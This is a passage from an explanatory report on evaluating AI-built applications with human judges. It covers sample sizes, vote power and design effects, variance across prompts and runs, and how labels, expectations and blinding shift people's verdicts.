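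The participants also gave 15 ratings from 1 to 5. AppLooper's applications averaged 3.80 for quality, compared with 3.17 for the other applications, and 3.80 for ease of use, compared with 2.87. None of the 15 differences remained significant after correction. As in the study of app-building tools, people's direct choices showed a clearer difference between the two sides than their ratings did.

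Only the requesters could say whether the finished application still felt like the problem they had first wanted to solve. Twelve said that AppLooper's closely did, and 14 said the same of the simpler system's. People still tended to prefer AppLooper's applications, even though these were, if anything, slightly further from the original idea. One participant was glad of useful features they hadn't thought of, and another noticed things they hadn't asked for but found the application more complete. An outside judge with a checklist might have marked the same additions as mistakes.

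Requesters can also be lenient. None of the final versions they judged had met the systems' own conditions for being ready. Building had stopped because the system ran out of rounds, kept hitting errors or had stopped making changes. The conditions were strict, since any reported issue sent a version back, but 11 participants reported at least one error or blockage in AppLooper's application, and 10 did in the other system's. Participants still judged 29 of AppLooper's 30 applications ready for release, and 28 of the other system's 30. The faults may have been minor. People who have watched their own idea turn into a working program may also forgive more than a stranger would.

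The study can't show that the extra checking agents caused the preference for AppLooper. AppLooper processed about 11 times as much text as the simpler system and took a median of 18.3 hours to produce the version that people judged, compared with less than one hour. Participants were not blinded, because the questionnaire showed which agents belonged to which application. Seeing that several agents had checked the work may have increased their trust. Nineteen people said that AppLooper's messages made them more confident, compared with six for the other system. Ten said that AppLooper's feedback made them less inclined to try the application again themselves, compared with three. That is a drawback when people are judging an application, because those who trust the agents' checks may stop checking it themselves.

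### When people help to build what others judge

The larger of the two *VibeJam* studies separated making from judging. Thirteen computer science undergraduates used the platform to make 22 browser games, sending the agent an average of about 13 prompts per game. For comparison, the researchers had the agent build games alone. In one version, it received only the task. In the other, it then received seven more prompts, taken from its own suggestions for improvement. Seven was the median number of prompts the students had used.

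The study's first two authors scored every game from 1 to 5 for following the task, enjoyment, creativity and style. Games made with a student's help scored higher on the last three than the agent's own games, and even the lowest-scoring of them did better than the agent's. There was no such gap on following the task, because most games had perfect scores.

This pattern makes sense if people contribute taste and ideas that the agent doesn't. A test that checked only whether each game matched its description would have missed the difference. But the scores came from two people who had helped create the platform and had an interest in showing that it was useful. Their agreement was also low (kappa = 0.23), and averaging their scores can't remove any bias they share.

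The students did not score the games in this comparison, so the result is not evidence that requesters were satisfied. A student might have loved a game that both researchers found dull, or might have given up on an idea they cared about and submitted whatever worked. Asking the students too would have taken little effort, and would have shown whether people who steer an agent get something better for themselves, for strangers, or for both.

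### Matching the judge to the claim

Professionals and ordinary users may judge design differently. Jung and colleagues cite earlier research in which expert taste matched the public's only moderately, and suggest that ordinary users may care more about novelty or a familiar brand than about fine typography. However, their own experts chose Bolt's pages in 48.9% of votes and Replit's in 38.9%, and the survey participants of Ortiz and colleagues also found Bolt's style more appealing than Replit's.

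That comparison covers only one pair of tools, and the two studies used different prompts and builds made about a month apart. Showing the same applications to both groups would be a much better test. The evaluator should then report the groups separately, because an average would hide any difference between designers and office workers. The choice of judges matters little if both groups prefer the same version of the habit tracker, but it determines which version wins if designers prefer the restrained one and everyone else prefers the one with the dancing mascot.

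Blinded professionals are the right judges of whether a tool produces professional-looking work, provided that some of the pages they see come from human designers. Code Arena's votes can support a claim about which model people like best when they try out web-building prompts, at least where the gaps between models are large. Those votes are poor evidence that nurses will find a medication chart easy to use. An evaluator making that claim needs to recruit nurses, who may be neither design experts nor the people who requested the chart.

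The owner of an application should judge whether it does what they wanted, preferably after using it for a while and without knowing which system built it. For example, flatmates who asked for a tracker that counts streaks can settle whether a missed day should reset the streak, and a designer who disagrees is wrong about what they want. But a specialist still needs to assess the tracker's security, because the flatmates can't vouch for it.

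## How many people, applications and votes are enough?

The number depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. Five people trying the shared habit tracker will probably run into many of its obvious faults. But if the same five people compare two versions and all prefer the same one, that is still weak evidence, because they would all agree one time in 16 even if they chose at random.

### How many faults will five people find?

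Imagine that the button for adding a habit is badly placed and 31% of users get stuck looking for it. Each tester then has a 69% chance of finding the button without trouble, and the chance that five testers all do so is 0.69⁵, or about 16%. The other 84% of the time, at least one tester gets stuck and the evaluator learns of the fault. If every fault has the same chance p of showing up with each tester, and the testers are independent, the share of faults that n testers can expect to reveal is:

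share of faults found = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each tester has a 31% chance of finding any given fault, five testers find about 84% of the faults. If that chance is 10%, five testers find about 41%, and it takes about 18 testers to reach 85%.

The 0.31 is an average from *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993), which fitted the formula to data on 11 interfaces. Researchers had watched people use five of them, and evaluators had inspected the other six for breaches of established design principles. Individual values of p ranged from 0.12 for a suite of office programs to 0.58 for a telephone banking system. Even on the banking system, p varied with the evaluators' expertise, from 0.21 for people who weren't usability specialists to 0.38 for specialists and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of interface. By the formula, five evaluators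 from the first group would find 69% of the faults, and five from the last group almost 99%.

Nielsen and Landauer also thought the right number depended on the project and wasn't always five. They weighed the cost of each extra evaluation against the value of the faults it would reveal. In their medium-sized example, four evaluations gave the best return on the money, but further ones were still worth their cost up to a total of 16.

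An evaluator can also estimate p, and the total number of faults N, from the first two testers:

p = 2 − (different faults found by the two together ÷ average number found by one)

N = average number found by one ÷ p

If two testers of the habit tracker find six faults each on average and ten different faults between them, p is 2 − 10/6 = 0.33 and N is 18, so about eight faults remain undiscovered. An estimate from two people is very rough. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, the estimated totals had a standard deviation of 21% with four testers and 9% with six.

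### Why five is often too few

*The Science of Usability Testing* (Fox, 2015) cites a 2001 report by Spool and Schroeder in which the first five people to test an online music shop found only 35% of its problems. Each of the 18 testers found at least one new problem, and some serious problems first appeared with later testers. UIE, the research company that ran the tests, estimated that the shop had more than 600 problems and that finding them all would take 90 tests.

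These results cast more doubt on the value of 0.31 for p than on the formula. If five people find 35% of the problems, p is about 0.08, and at that value 90 people would leave fewer than one of 600 problems undiscovered. UIE suggests that p was low because shopping sites can be more complex than the software in earlier studies. In complexity, a generated one-page pill reminder is probably closer to that earlier software, and a hospital booking system is probably closer to a shopping site.

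An average value of p can also mislead, because some faults affect far more users than others. Suppose half of the habit tracker's faults each affect 60% of users and the other half each affect 2%. The average is still 31%, but five testers would find 99% of the common faults and only 10% of the rare ones, or 54% overall. The rare faults may be the worst, such as a streak that disappears for anyone who travels to another time zone. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* therefore limits the claim to problems that affect at least 31% of users, on the tasks the testers were given. If no task includes reloading the page, more testers are unlikely to discover that reloading loses the data.

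The share of problems a test finds also depends on who happens to take part. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people and then drew random groups from them. Fox describes the product as a weekly time sheet and reports that groups of five found 85% of the problems on average, as the rule predicts. But one group of five found 99% and another only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%. These are percentages of the problems that the 60 people found between them, so they leave out any problem that all 60 missed.

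Adding observers can help, just as adding testers can. Fox describes an experiment in which four evaluators watched the same recordings of usability tests. They reported 93 different problems, of which 20% were noticed by all four evaluators and 46% by only one. In another study, four laboratories tested the same calendar program using their own methods and reported 162 problems, of which only 13 appeared in more than one laboratory's report. A lone evaluator watching five people use a habit tracker will probably miss some of what happens on the screen.

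As a general guide, Fox suggests 5 to 10 people per user group for finding problems and 20 to 30 for measuring things such as task times. More are needed if the system is complex, the users are diverse or there is only one round of testing. For a product with distinct groups of users, Nielsen (2000) recommends three or four people from each group if there are two groups, and three from each if there are more. For a medication app, that could mean three patients, three relatives and three nurses. Testing three nurses could show that a button is confusing, but three are too few to estimate what share of nurses it confuses.

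Five people per round is still a sensible choice when the evaluator can have the agent fix the faults they find and then test again. But the list of faults describes only the application those people used. If the agent builds the tracker again from the same prompt, the new application may have different faults.

### Is one application good enough?

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether enough people can use the application. Frick, Dodge and colleagues point out that the fault-finding formula was not meant for this question. They propose a sequential test developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, in which the evaluator checks the evidence after each person and stops once it is strong enough to answer yes or no.

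For example, the flatmates might call the tracker effective if 90% of people can record a run, and ineffective if only 60% can. Each success is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely with an effective tracker as with an ineffective one, and each failure is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 times as likely. The evaluator multiplies these ratios together as results come in, and stops when the product rises above 19 or falls below 1/19. This keeps the risk of accepting an ineffective tracker, or rejecting an effective one, at about 5%. The evaluator would accept the tracker if the first eight people all succeeded, or reject it if the first three all failed.

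The limits have to be fixed in advance. Someone who runs an ordinary significance test after each person and stops at the first significant result will get a false positive much more often than the test's 5% rate.

### How many votes show which version is better?

Ranking two versions takes far more people than finding their faults, because the evaluator has to tell a slight preference from chance. If people have no real preference, the share of votes for version A will vary around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n, where n is the number of votes. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. The evaluator also wants a good chance of getting such a result when the preference is real. That chance is the power of the study. For 80% power, the true win rate has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off, which gives:

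n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))]² / (w − 0.5)²

Here w is the true win rate, and n counts only independent votes for one side or the other.

| True win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 50 |

Detecting a preference that is half as far from 50% takes about four times as many votes. Fifty votes can therefore be enough to show a clear favourite, but they are usually too few to detect a preference of 55 to 45.

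An evaluator has to collect many more votes than the formula requires, because some will be unusable. Ortiz and colleagues started with 4,410 comparisons. After they left out unsuitable participants, applications that failed to appear and answers of "no preference", only about 16% gave a usable choice on overall ease. At that rate, getting 780 usable choices between two tools would take almost 4,900 comparisons, more than the survey collected for all three pairs of tools.

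Each pair of tools in that study had between 309 and 401 usable comparisons, including those with no preference. If the votes were independent, that was enough to detect a 60% win rate reliably, but not a 55% one. The experts Jung and colleagues recruited cast an average of about 91 votes per pair of tools, which would be enough to detect a win rate of about 65% reliably. Ranking models can detect somewhat smaller preferences because they also use indirect evidence from other pairs.

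Testing many pairs also produces false positives. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and even if all the tools were equally good, about two pairs would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. The strictest common correction divides that 5% by 45, which raises the number of votes each pair needs to detect a 60% win rate from about 190 to about 420. Ortiz and colleagues used a milder correction, which limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results.

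### Why 600 votes can be worth only 245

The calculation also assumes that the votes are independent, and they rarely are. A judge who loves bright colours may repeatedly choose the same tool's applications. If an application has a broken sign-up form, everyone who judges it will tend to vote against it. Another vote from the same judge, or on the same application, therefore adds less information than a vote from a new judge on a new application.

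Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of votes per judge, and ρ measures how similar one judge's votes are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical votes. Dividing the total number of votes by the design effect gives the number of independent votes that would carry the same information.

If 20 people cast 30 votes each and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the 600 votes carry about as much information as 245 independent votes. Asking each person for another 30 votes would double the total to 1,200 but raise the equivalent number of independent votes only to about 304. Recruiting another 20 people for 30 votes each would raise it to about 490. With only 20 people, it could never pass 400, however many votes each person cast.

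The same calculation suggests that Jung and colleagues lost a smaller share of information than of votes when their experts cast an average of 21 votes each instead of the 60 requested. If ρ is 0.05, the 4,075 votes they received carry as much information as about 2,040 independent votes, and the full 11,640 would have carried as much as about 2,950. The experts would have had to cast almost three times as many votes to provide 45% more information. ρ in their study could be higher or lower than 0.05.

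Public votes can be unevenly spread among voters as well as dependent. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed more than 1.2 million votes on chat models and found that the most active 1% of voters, identified by network address, had cast 22% of them. These voters cast about 70 votes each, compared with an average of 2.5 for everyone else.

They also show how much the choice of error bar can matter. When they estimated how quickly verdicts changed from month to month, the standard error was 0.07 percentage points if they allowed only for correlation between votes on the same pair of models. It rose to 0.18 when they also allowed for correlation between votes cast in the same week, which can arise because events such as a change to the website affect thousands of votes at once. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, ignoring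 the correlation within weeks shrank the standard error as much as collecting six or seven times as much data would have.

### A thousand votes on one application

Suppose two models each build the habit tracker once, and 1,000 people compare the results. If 70% prefer model A's tracker, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so there is little doubt about which tracker people like more. But another thousand votes on the same two trackers would not show whether model A had a lucky run, or whether it is good at habit trackers and bad at booking pages.

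The evaluator needs to separate three sources of variation. The judges differ in taste, the prompts suit some models better than others, and repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt give different applications. For a comparison of two models in which each vote comes from a different person, the uncertainty is roughly:

variance of win rate = prompt variance / prompts + run variance / (prompts × runs per prompt) + vote variance / votes

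For example, suppose model A's true win rate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points from prompt to prompt and 10 points from run to run. When the win rate is near 50%, a single vote then adds chance variation of about 47 points. The table shows how precisely 1,000 votes would measure A's overall win rate, depending on how the evaluator spreads them.

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Votes per pair of applications | Standard error (points) |
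|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 18.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 5.9 |
| 25 | 2 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 1 | 20 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 2.3 |

With one prompt and one run, the margin of error for the model is about 35 points rather than three, so a 70% win rate would be compatible with model B being better overall. Spreading the same number of votes over 50 prompts reduces the margin to about six points. If 20 people cast all those votes and ρ is again 0.05, the standard error rises from 2.9 to about 3.8 points.

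Tran and colleagues compared regrading the same applications with rebuilding them, and one precise score seems to have been a poor guide to the model. Regrading a fixed set of Gemini 3.1 Pro's applications gave an average of 37.6%, with a standard error of only 1.0. New builds from the same specifications averaged 19.4%, with a standard error of 3.5. The fixed set was probably lucky, which regrading could not reveal. For GPT-5.2, the two averages were almost the same, at 51.3% and 51.6%, so the problem doesn't always arise.

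### How to divide a fixed budget

More prompts are usually the best use of extra money when the claim is about a model or tool, but each one requires new applications, and those can be expensive. The best number of votes for each pair of applications depends on the costs:

votes per pair = √[(cost of a pair / cost of a vote) × (vote variance / variance between pairs)]

The variance between pairs combines the variation from prompts and runs. If building a pair of applications costs $72 and a vote costs $2, the best number of votes per pair, using the figures in the example, is about 15. A budget of $5,000 would then pay for 49 pairs, each from a different prompt, and the standard error would be about 3.1 points. Building only ten pairs would leave enough money for more than 2,000 votes, but the standard error would be 5.8 points. If a pair cost only $8, the best number would be about five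 votes per pair.

Building several applications for a few of the prompts is worthwhile, even though it makes the overall average slightly less precise. With one run per prompt, the evaluator can't tell whether a tool that did badly on booking pages is bad at them or just had one unlucky run. Three runs on ten of the prompts would give a rough idea of how much luck matters, which is more useful than the average to someone who plans to ask for a single application.

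The evaluator can also gain precision without increasing the budget by using the same prompts for every model and having each judge see several tools. The budget should include a small pilot to measure ρ and the variances in these formulas, which are guesses until then.

The advice changes if the claim is about one application. The flatmates already have their tracker and want to know whether other people would like it, so they should spend the whole budget on recruiting people to judge it.

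### Error bars on benchmark scores

Automated benchmarks have the same problem, although they don't depend on votes. Tran and colleagues give a standard error for every model's score, citing Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). They calculate it as s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores across applications and n is the number of applications in the test set, which is 50. The top model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 61.8% with a standard error of 4.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 71%.

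Counting applications was the right choice because workflows in the same application tend to pass or fail together, for instance when nobody can sign up. Treating the test set's 473 workflows as independent results would have given a standard error of only about 2.2 points. Comparing that with the standard error from counting applications suggests that the 473 workflows gave about as much information as 106 independent ones.

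Claude Opus 4.6 came second, 4.2 points behind. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 6.4 points, and a study would need about 900 specifications to detect a true gap of that size with 80% power. But both models built from the same specifications, so an evaluator can compare them one specification at a time. If the models' scores had a correlation of 0.6, for example, the standard error of the gap would fall to 4.1 points and about 370 specifications would be enough, which is still far more than 50. Tran and colleagues advise caution about models that are nearly tied.

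People choosing between two models learn more from the standard error of the gap between them than from separate error bars, especially if both were tested on the same prompts. Evaluators should also decide before the study how large a difference would matter. There is no reason to collect the 780 votes needed to detect a 55% win rate if that rate wouldn't change anyone's choice of tool.

### What the main studies can support

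The studies in the table differ in whether they sampled people, applications or votes most heavily, and no single column shows which study is strongest. Chi and colleagues have two rows because they collected two datasets.

| Study | Judges | Prompts | Applications | Verdicts | What the sample can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues, human check | 3 | 6 | 18 | 1,401 steps, each marked by two people | Whether browser agents mark steps as people do, but not a ranking of models by people |
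| Zhang and colleagues | 20 | 60 | Up to 13 per prompt | One judge per prompt | Large differences in how often applications work, but not the user experience of any one application |
| Ortiz and colleagues | 205 | 96 | 288 | 1,986 comparisons, 1,071 of them usable | Average first impressions of three tools, but not how much a tool's results vary between runs |
| Jung and colleagues | 194 | 30 | 300 | 4,075 votes | Professionals' preference for the best tools' pages over the worst tools', but not the order of tools with similar scores |
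| He and colleagues | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 overall preferences | A large difference in what requesters prefer, but not a small one |
| Chi and colleagues, preferences | Code Arena visitors | One per comparison | Two per comparison | 6,858 votes | How well automated judges predict people's choices on average, but not which application in a given pair is better |
| Chi and colleagues, requirements | People checking an AI model's labels | 67 game projects | 222 versions | 412 requirements | How well automated judges notice broken features in games, but not in other applications |
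| Chen, Zheng and Zhu | 398,059 voter identifiers | Visitors' own | None (chat answers) | 1,260,967 votes | How verdicts on unchanged chat models move over time, but not how people judge applications |

The number of verdicts can be a poor guide to how much a study can prove. Chi and colleagues have one vote for each pair of applications, which is far too few to judge any particular pair. It is a good design for testing an automated judge, though, because the votes cover thousands of different applications. If the automated judge agrees with people about 70% of the time, 6,858 votes are enough to measure that rate to within about one percentage point. The 412 requirements are effectively a much smaller sample, because they come from 67 projects and only 89 of them describe features that worked.

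He and colleagues show that a small sample can be enough when the difference is as large as 20 preferences to three. Each requester asked for a different application, so the result doesn't depend on one application that happened to turn out well. But with 23 clear preferences, the study had little chance of detecting a 60% win rate.

None of these studies was designed to have people judge several applications built by the same model from the same prompt. So they can show which tool people preferred on average, but not how much the result depends on luck when someone asks for one habit tracker.

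## Do labels, reputation and hopes change the verdict?

What a judge believes before opening the habit tracker could change the verdict, even though the application is the same. The judge may have heard that a famous company's model built it, or that AI-built applications tend to break, and may already have an idea of what a good habit tracker looks like.

### Two opposite predictions

According to expectation-confirmation theory, people's satisfaction with a product depends on how well it performs compared with what they expected. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* traces the theory to work by Oliver in 1980 and by Bhattacherjee in 2001, who found that people tend to keep using a system that confirms their expectations. Disappointment affects satisfaction more than a pleasant surprise does. Under this theory, a judge who expects a brilliant tracker will be harsher on an ordinary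 one than a judge who expects little, which is called a contrast effect.

The rival prediction, called assimilation, is that the verdict moves towards the expectation. A judge who expects a good tracker may look for its strengths, excuse a slow page and give it a higher rating.

A simple formula can illustrate both:

rating = quality + k × (expectation − quality)

Here quality is the rating the judge would give with no expectations. If k is positive, the judge assimilates, and if it is negative, the judge contrasts. Suppose the tracker's quality is 3 out of 5 and the judge expected a 5. With k at 0.25 the rating is 3.5, and with k at −0.25 it is 2.5. If half the judges assimilate and half contrast by these amounts, the average stays at 3, although expectations have moved every rating by half a point. Expectations could therefore be making judges disagree even when a study finds no average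 effect.

Whether ratings move towards or away from an expectation may depend on how wrong the expectation is. In *An exploration of the relation between expectations and user experience*, Michalco and colleagues had people read a review of a simple online game, then play the game and rate it. Ratings moved towards people's expectations when the game confirmed them and away when it didn't, and the bigger the mismatch, the further away they moved. Praise could therefore raise ratings of a decent habit tracker but lower ratings of one that loses its data.

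Raita and Oulasvirta gave people different product reviews to read before a usability test. According to *People more likely to enjoy new phone if expectations favorable, study finds* (2010), those who expected a device to be good forgave its usability problems. The effect was strong in the short term, and the researchers were still studying whether it would last.

Assimilation also seems to be common outside the laboratory. *What You Expect is What You Get* found it in interviews with moviegoers before and after a film, and in more than 1.5 million ratings of about 2,500 films and video games. But people choose their own films and often know what they like, so someone who expects to enjoy a film and then does may simply have predicted well.

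Reputation can also change what the words on a rating scale mean, so "good" may mean "good for that brand". Dimofte and Johansson (2009), in *Scale-dependent automatic shifts in brand evaluation standards*, found that people could rate one brand as objectively worse than another and still perceive it as equal or better on a verbal scale. For a generated application, a question about how many seconds a page took to load should be less open to this shift than a scale from "poor" to "excellent".

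### Telling people that an AI is helping

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient that patients believe in. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested a software equivalent. They told people that an AI would adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, but no AI was involved and nothing was adjusted.

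The analysis of the first experiment covered 255 people, who each tried the same 20 puzzles. One group expected the AI to respond to their mistakes, another expected it to read their stress from a webcam, and a third expected no adjustment. The first group had higher expectations of their own performance than the third, and still judged it more highly afterwards. The webcam story made no detectable difference. The groups solved 71.1%, 67.6% and 70.6% of the puzzles respectively, and neither AI group differed significantly from the third.

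The webcam story worked in the second experiment, where 75 people did 40 puzzles with the imaginary AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with it and 21.1 without it, but they solved about 24 either way. Their opinion of their own performance fell after they tried the puzzles, but it remained higher for the puzzles done with the imaginary AI.

These people were rating their own performance rather than the software's usability, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about questions such as "Did this application help you?" Evaluators can also count completed tasks, a measure that the description didn't shift in either experiment.

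A warning may not be enough to lower expectations. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told one group that an AI had improved earlier users' performance and another that it had made performance worse and raised stress. The 64 people in the analysis then did a letter-recognition task twice, once with the sham AI supposedly on and once with it off. On average, both groups expected to do better with it on. They were slightly faster (604 milliseconds against 611) and slightly more accurate (90.1% against 89.4%) with it on, but these differences were far too small for anyone to notice.

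The sham AI scored 67.7 on the System Usability Scale among people who had read the positive description and 64.6 among those who had read the negative one. Kloft and colleagues could not distinguish this difference from chance, but the margin of error is about eight points, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Also, only 27 of the 64 people said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI.

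In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description, and some had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Even this group expected to be faster with the AI, though they no longer expected to give more correct answers.

A later experiment separated expectations from experience more clearly. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (Von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) describes a test in which 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. Each student used the mouse under three different descriptions of it, given in varying order.

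| What the students believed | Expected performance (1–7) | Usability (0–100) | Missed clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mouse | 3.61 | 83.2 | 9.0% |
| Predictive AI corrects the cursor | 5.57 | 82.7 | 8.2% |
| AI adapts the mouse to body signals | 5.64 | 73.3 | 9.0% |

Both AI stories raised expectations by about two points, but neither made people more accurate or led them to rate the mouse as more usable. The drop to 73.3 could be a contrast effect. It could also be chance, because the three scores differed significantly in one statistical test but not in another that was better suited to the data. The fake sensor may also have played a part, since students had to rest their left hand on it in that condition and one complained of having to concentrate on it.

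In interviews, though, students described the mouse with "predictive AI" as smoother and faster, and nobody suspected a trick. A questionnaire can therefore miss beliefs that come up in conversation. An evaluator who relies on quotations from enthusiastic users of a generated application may be recording what those users hoped for.

Entertainment software may be more prone to this effect. In *Player experience and deceptive expectations of difficulty adaptation in digital games*, Denisova and Cairns misled players about whether a game adjusted its difficulty to them. Kosch and colleagues report that players who believed the game was adapting found it more immersive.

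Labels can lower ratings as well. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered people a choice between a chat model with five stars for performance and a more energy-efficient one with three. Both options were actually the same model. The 68 people who chose three stars gave a median satisfaction rating of 5.33, compared with 6.00 among the 105 who chose five. This fits assimilation, but people picked their own label, and those who chose to save energy may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their ratings.

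### Labels that name the maker

Experiments on writing have produced mixed results. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people compared pairs of story passages and chose the better match for a literary style. They chose the AI's version 55.3% of the time when they didn't know who had written it, and labels naming the author clearly shifted their choices. Automated judges chose the AI's version only 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct. The effect was about as large with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" as with the original labels, which could have exaggerated it by naming a celebrated author and GPT-4.

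Todasco (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no penalty for AI authorship on average when 254 people each read one very short story with a human label, an AI label or no label. But readers thought a story with a human label had taken much longer to write, and those who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more. The other experiment instead put two versions side by side, which may have made the label more important to the choice.

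Reviewers' own habits seem to affect how they judge software. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. For each engineer, they randomly varied whether each piece appeared to be by a junior or senior colleague, and whether that colleague appeared to have used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. The seniority label affected both, and engineers rated identical code as less readable and less secure when they thought a junior colleague had written it.

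Butler and colleagues contrast this with a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. That penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to write code. The two results are therefore compatible, and a penalty for AI-built applications may depend on whether the judges are office workers who distrust AI or developers who use it every day.

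However, some of the Microsoft engineers may have overlooked the AI label, which appeared in the short message accompanying the code. AI came up in 12% of the written feedback on code with the AI label and 3% of the feedback on other code. Some engineers clearly noticed the label, but these figures don't show how many.

### How much of this is about applications?

Very little of the evidence on authorship labels comes from working applications. Some participants reviewed code, and others read stories. The experiments on reviews and sham AI used running software or real devices, but an AI had not built them from a prompt. The obvious experiment would have people use the same generated application under randomly assigned labels, such as "built by AI", "built by a professional" and the name of a well-known model, but none of the experiments described here did that.

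Interface prototypes are closer to applications. In *Usable but Conventional* (Romero, Wiese and colleagues, 2026), 92 students rated ten designs for the same educational system. AI tools made five and a researcher with design experience made the other five, and the questionnaire didn't show which were which. On a short version of the User Experience Questionnaire, which runs from −3 to +3, the AI designs averaged about 0.43 and the human ones about 0.37. The best AI design scored 0.72 and the best human one 0.70.

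Students who didn't know who made each design saw little difference between the AI and human designs. No students saw the same designs labeled by maker, so the study can't show whether knowing the maker would have changed the scores. All the human designs came from one person, who may have been better or worse than most designers.

There is even less evidence on the names of particular models, and some of it comes from automated judges. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between texts. Gemini's preference for texts labeled as Claude's rose from 11.3% to 51.4%. People might also react to the names, but this experiment can't show how strongly.

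Labels probably affect verdicts on AI-generated applications, since they have affected verdicts on several other products, but the size and direction of the effect are unknown. A sign-up form that does nothing will probably affect the verdict more than any label, so labels may matter most when two applications both work and the judge has only a few minutes with each.

### Two requesters and one vague prompt

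People can hope for different things from an application even when nobody has seen a label. Suppose two people send the same prompt: "Make a habit tracker I can share with my flatmate." The first imagines a friendly contest, with a weekly winner and missed days marked in red. The second is getting back into exercise after an illness and imagines quiet encouragement, with missed days left blank.

The agent happens to build the contest, and both people receive the same application. The first gives it a 5 and the second gives it a 2. Neither has made a mistake, and the average of 3.5 describes neither person's experience. An evaluator who had asked only one of them would have recorded that person's score as the quality of the application.

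The tracker records habits and shares them with a flatmate, which is everything the prompt mentions. The three-point gap comes from decisions the prompt left open, so each verdict partly depends on details the prompt didn't specify. Adjusting for lenient and harsh judges won't remove this effect, because the second person may be generous about every other application and still dislike this one.

Making the agent a better programmer won't close the gap either, because even a flawless version of the contest would be the wrong application for the second person. The agent could ask a question before building, but many evaluations don't let it ask.

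Still, some of this disagreement is informative. If 80 out of 100 people who send this prompt want a contest, an agent that builds one guesses better than an agent that builds the quiet version. Guessing well is part of what people want from these tools. To measure it, an evaluator needs many people who would really send the same prompt, each judging the result by what they wanted.

### What blinding leaves behind

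The simplest way to keep a tool's reputation from influencing judges is blinding, which means not telling them which tool built each application. Whoever runs the evaluation also has to remove less obvious clues, such as a "made with" badge, a web address containing the tool's name or a standard sign-in page. Hosting every application on the same service, as Ortiz and colleagues did, helps keep the addresses from revealing the tool.

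A recognisable house style is harder to remove. If one tool nearly always uses rounded cards, a purple background and the same icons, a judge who has seen ten of its applications may recognise the eleventh. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) describes research in which software could tell different models' writing apart by features such as word choice and formatting. This doesn't show that people can recognise which tool built an application, but it makes the possibility worth checking. Altering the style isn't a solution, because the style is part of what the judge is supposed to evaluate.

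A judge may also prefer a style without recognising its source. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), automated judges of medical answers kept most of their preference for their own model's answers when they couldn't see the models' names.

People speculate about who made a work even when nobody tells them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines how readers come to suspect that AI wrote a book with no AI label. For *Beauty Is Human* (2026), Chen surveyed 11,123 people, who chose a favourite from 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and guessed which ones a person had made. For every picture, people who liked it were more likely to believe a person had made it. The belief may have made them like it more, or they may have reasoned that anything they liked so much had to be human work.

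An evaluator can test the blinding by asking judges, after they give their verdicts, to guess which tool built the application. With three equally common tools, about 33 out of 100 judges would be right by chance. If 60 are right, the blinding has failed for many of them. If the guesses are no better than chance, the tools' actual reputations probably had little influence on the ranking, though a judge may still have favoured an application because of a wrong guess. Chen's survey is also a reason to interpret the guesses carefully, because a judge who loved the tracker may name the company they admire most.

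Blinding also removes the effect of brand, which matters in ordinary use. ISO counts brand image among the influences on user experience, and most customers know which product they are paying for. A blinded test is the right way to compare what two tools can build, but it may be a poor predictor of how satisfied each company's customers will be.

### Assigning labels at random

Random labels let an evaluator measure the influence of reputation. Suppose judges rate two habit trackers, and chance decides whether each judge sees a tracker under the name of a famous company or an unknown start-up. The average ratings might look like this:

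| | Famous company's name | Unknown start-up's name |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker A | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Tracker B | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The famous name adds 0.4 points to either tracker's score, and A scores 0.6 points higher than B under either name. If the famous company really built A and the start-up built B, a study with truthful labels would report a one-point gap, 4.2 against 3.2, although 0.4 points of it came from the names.

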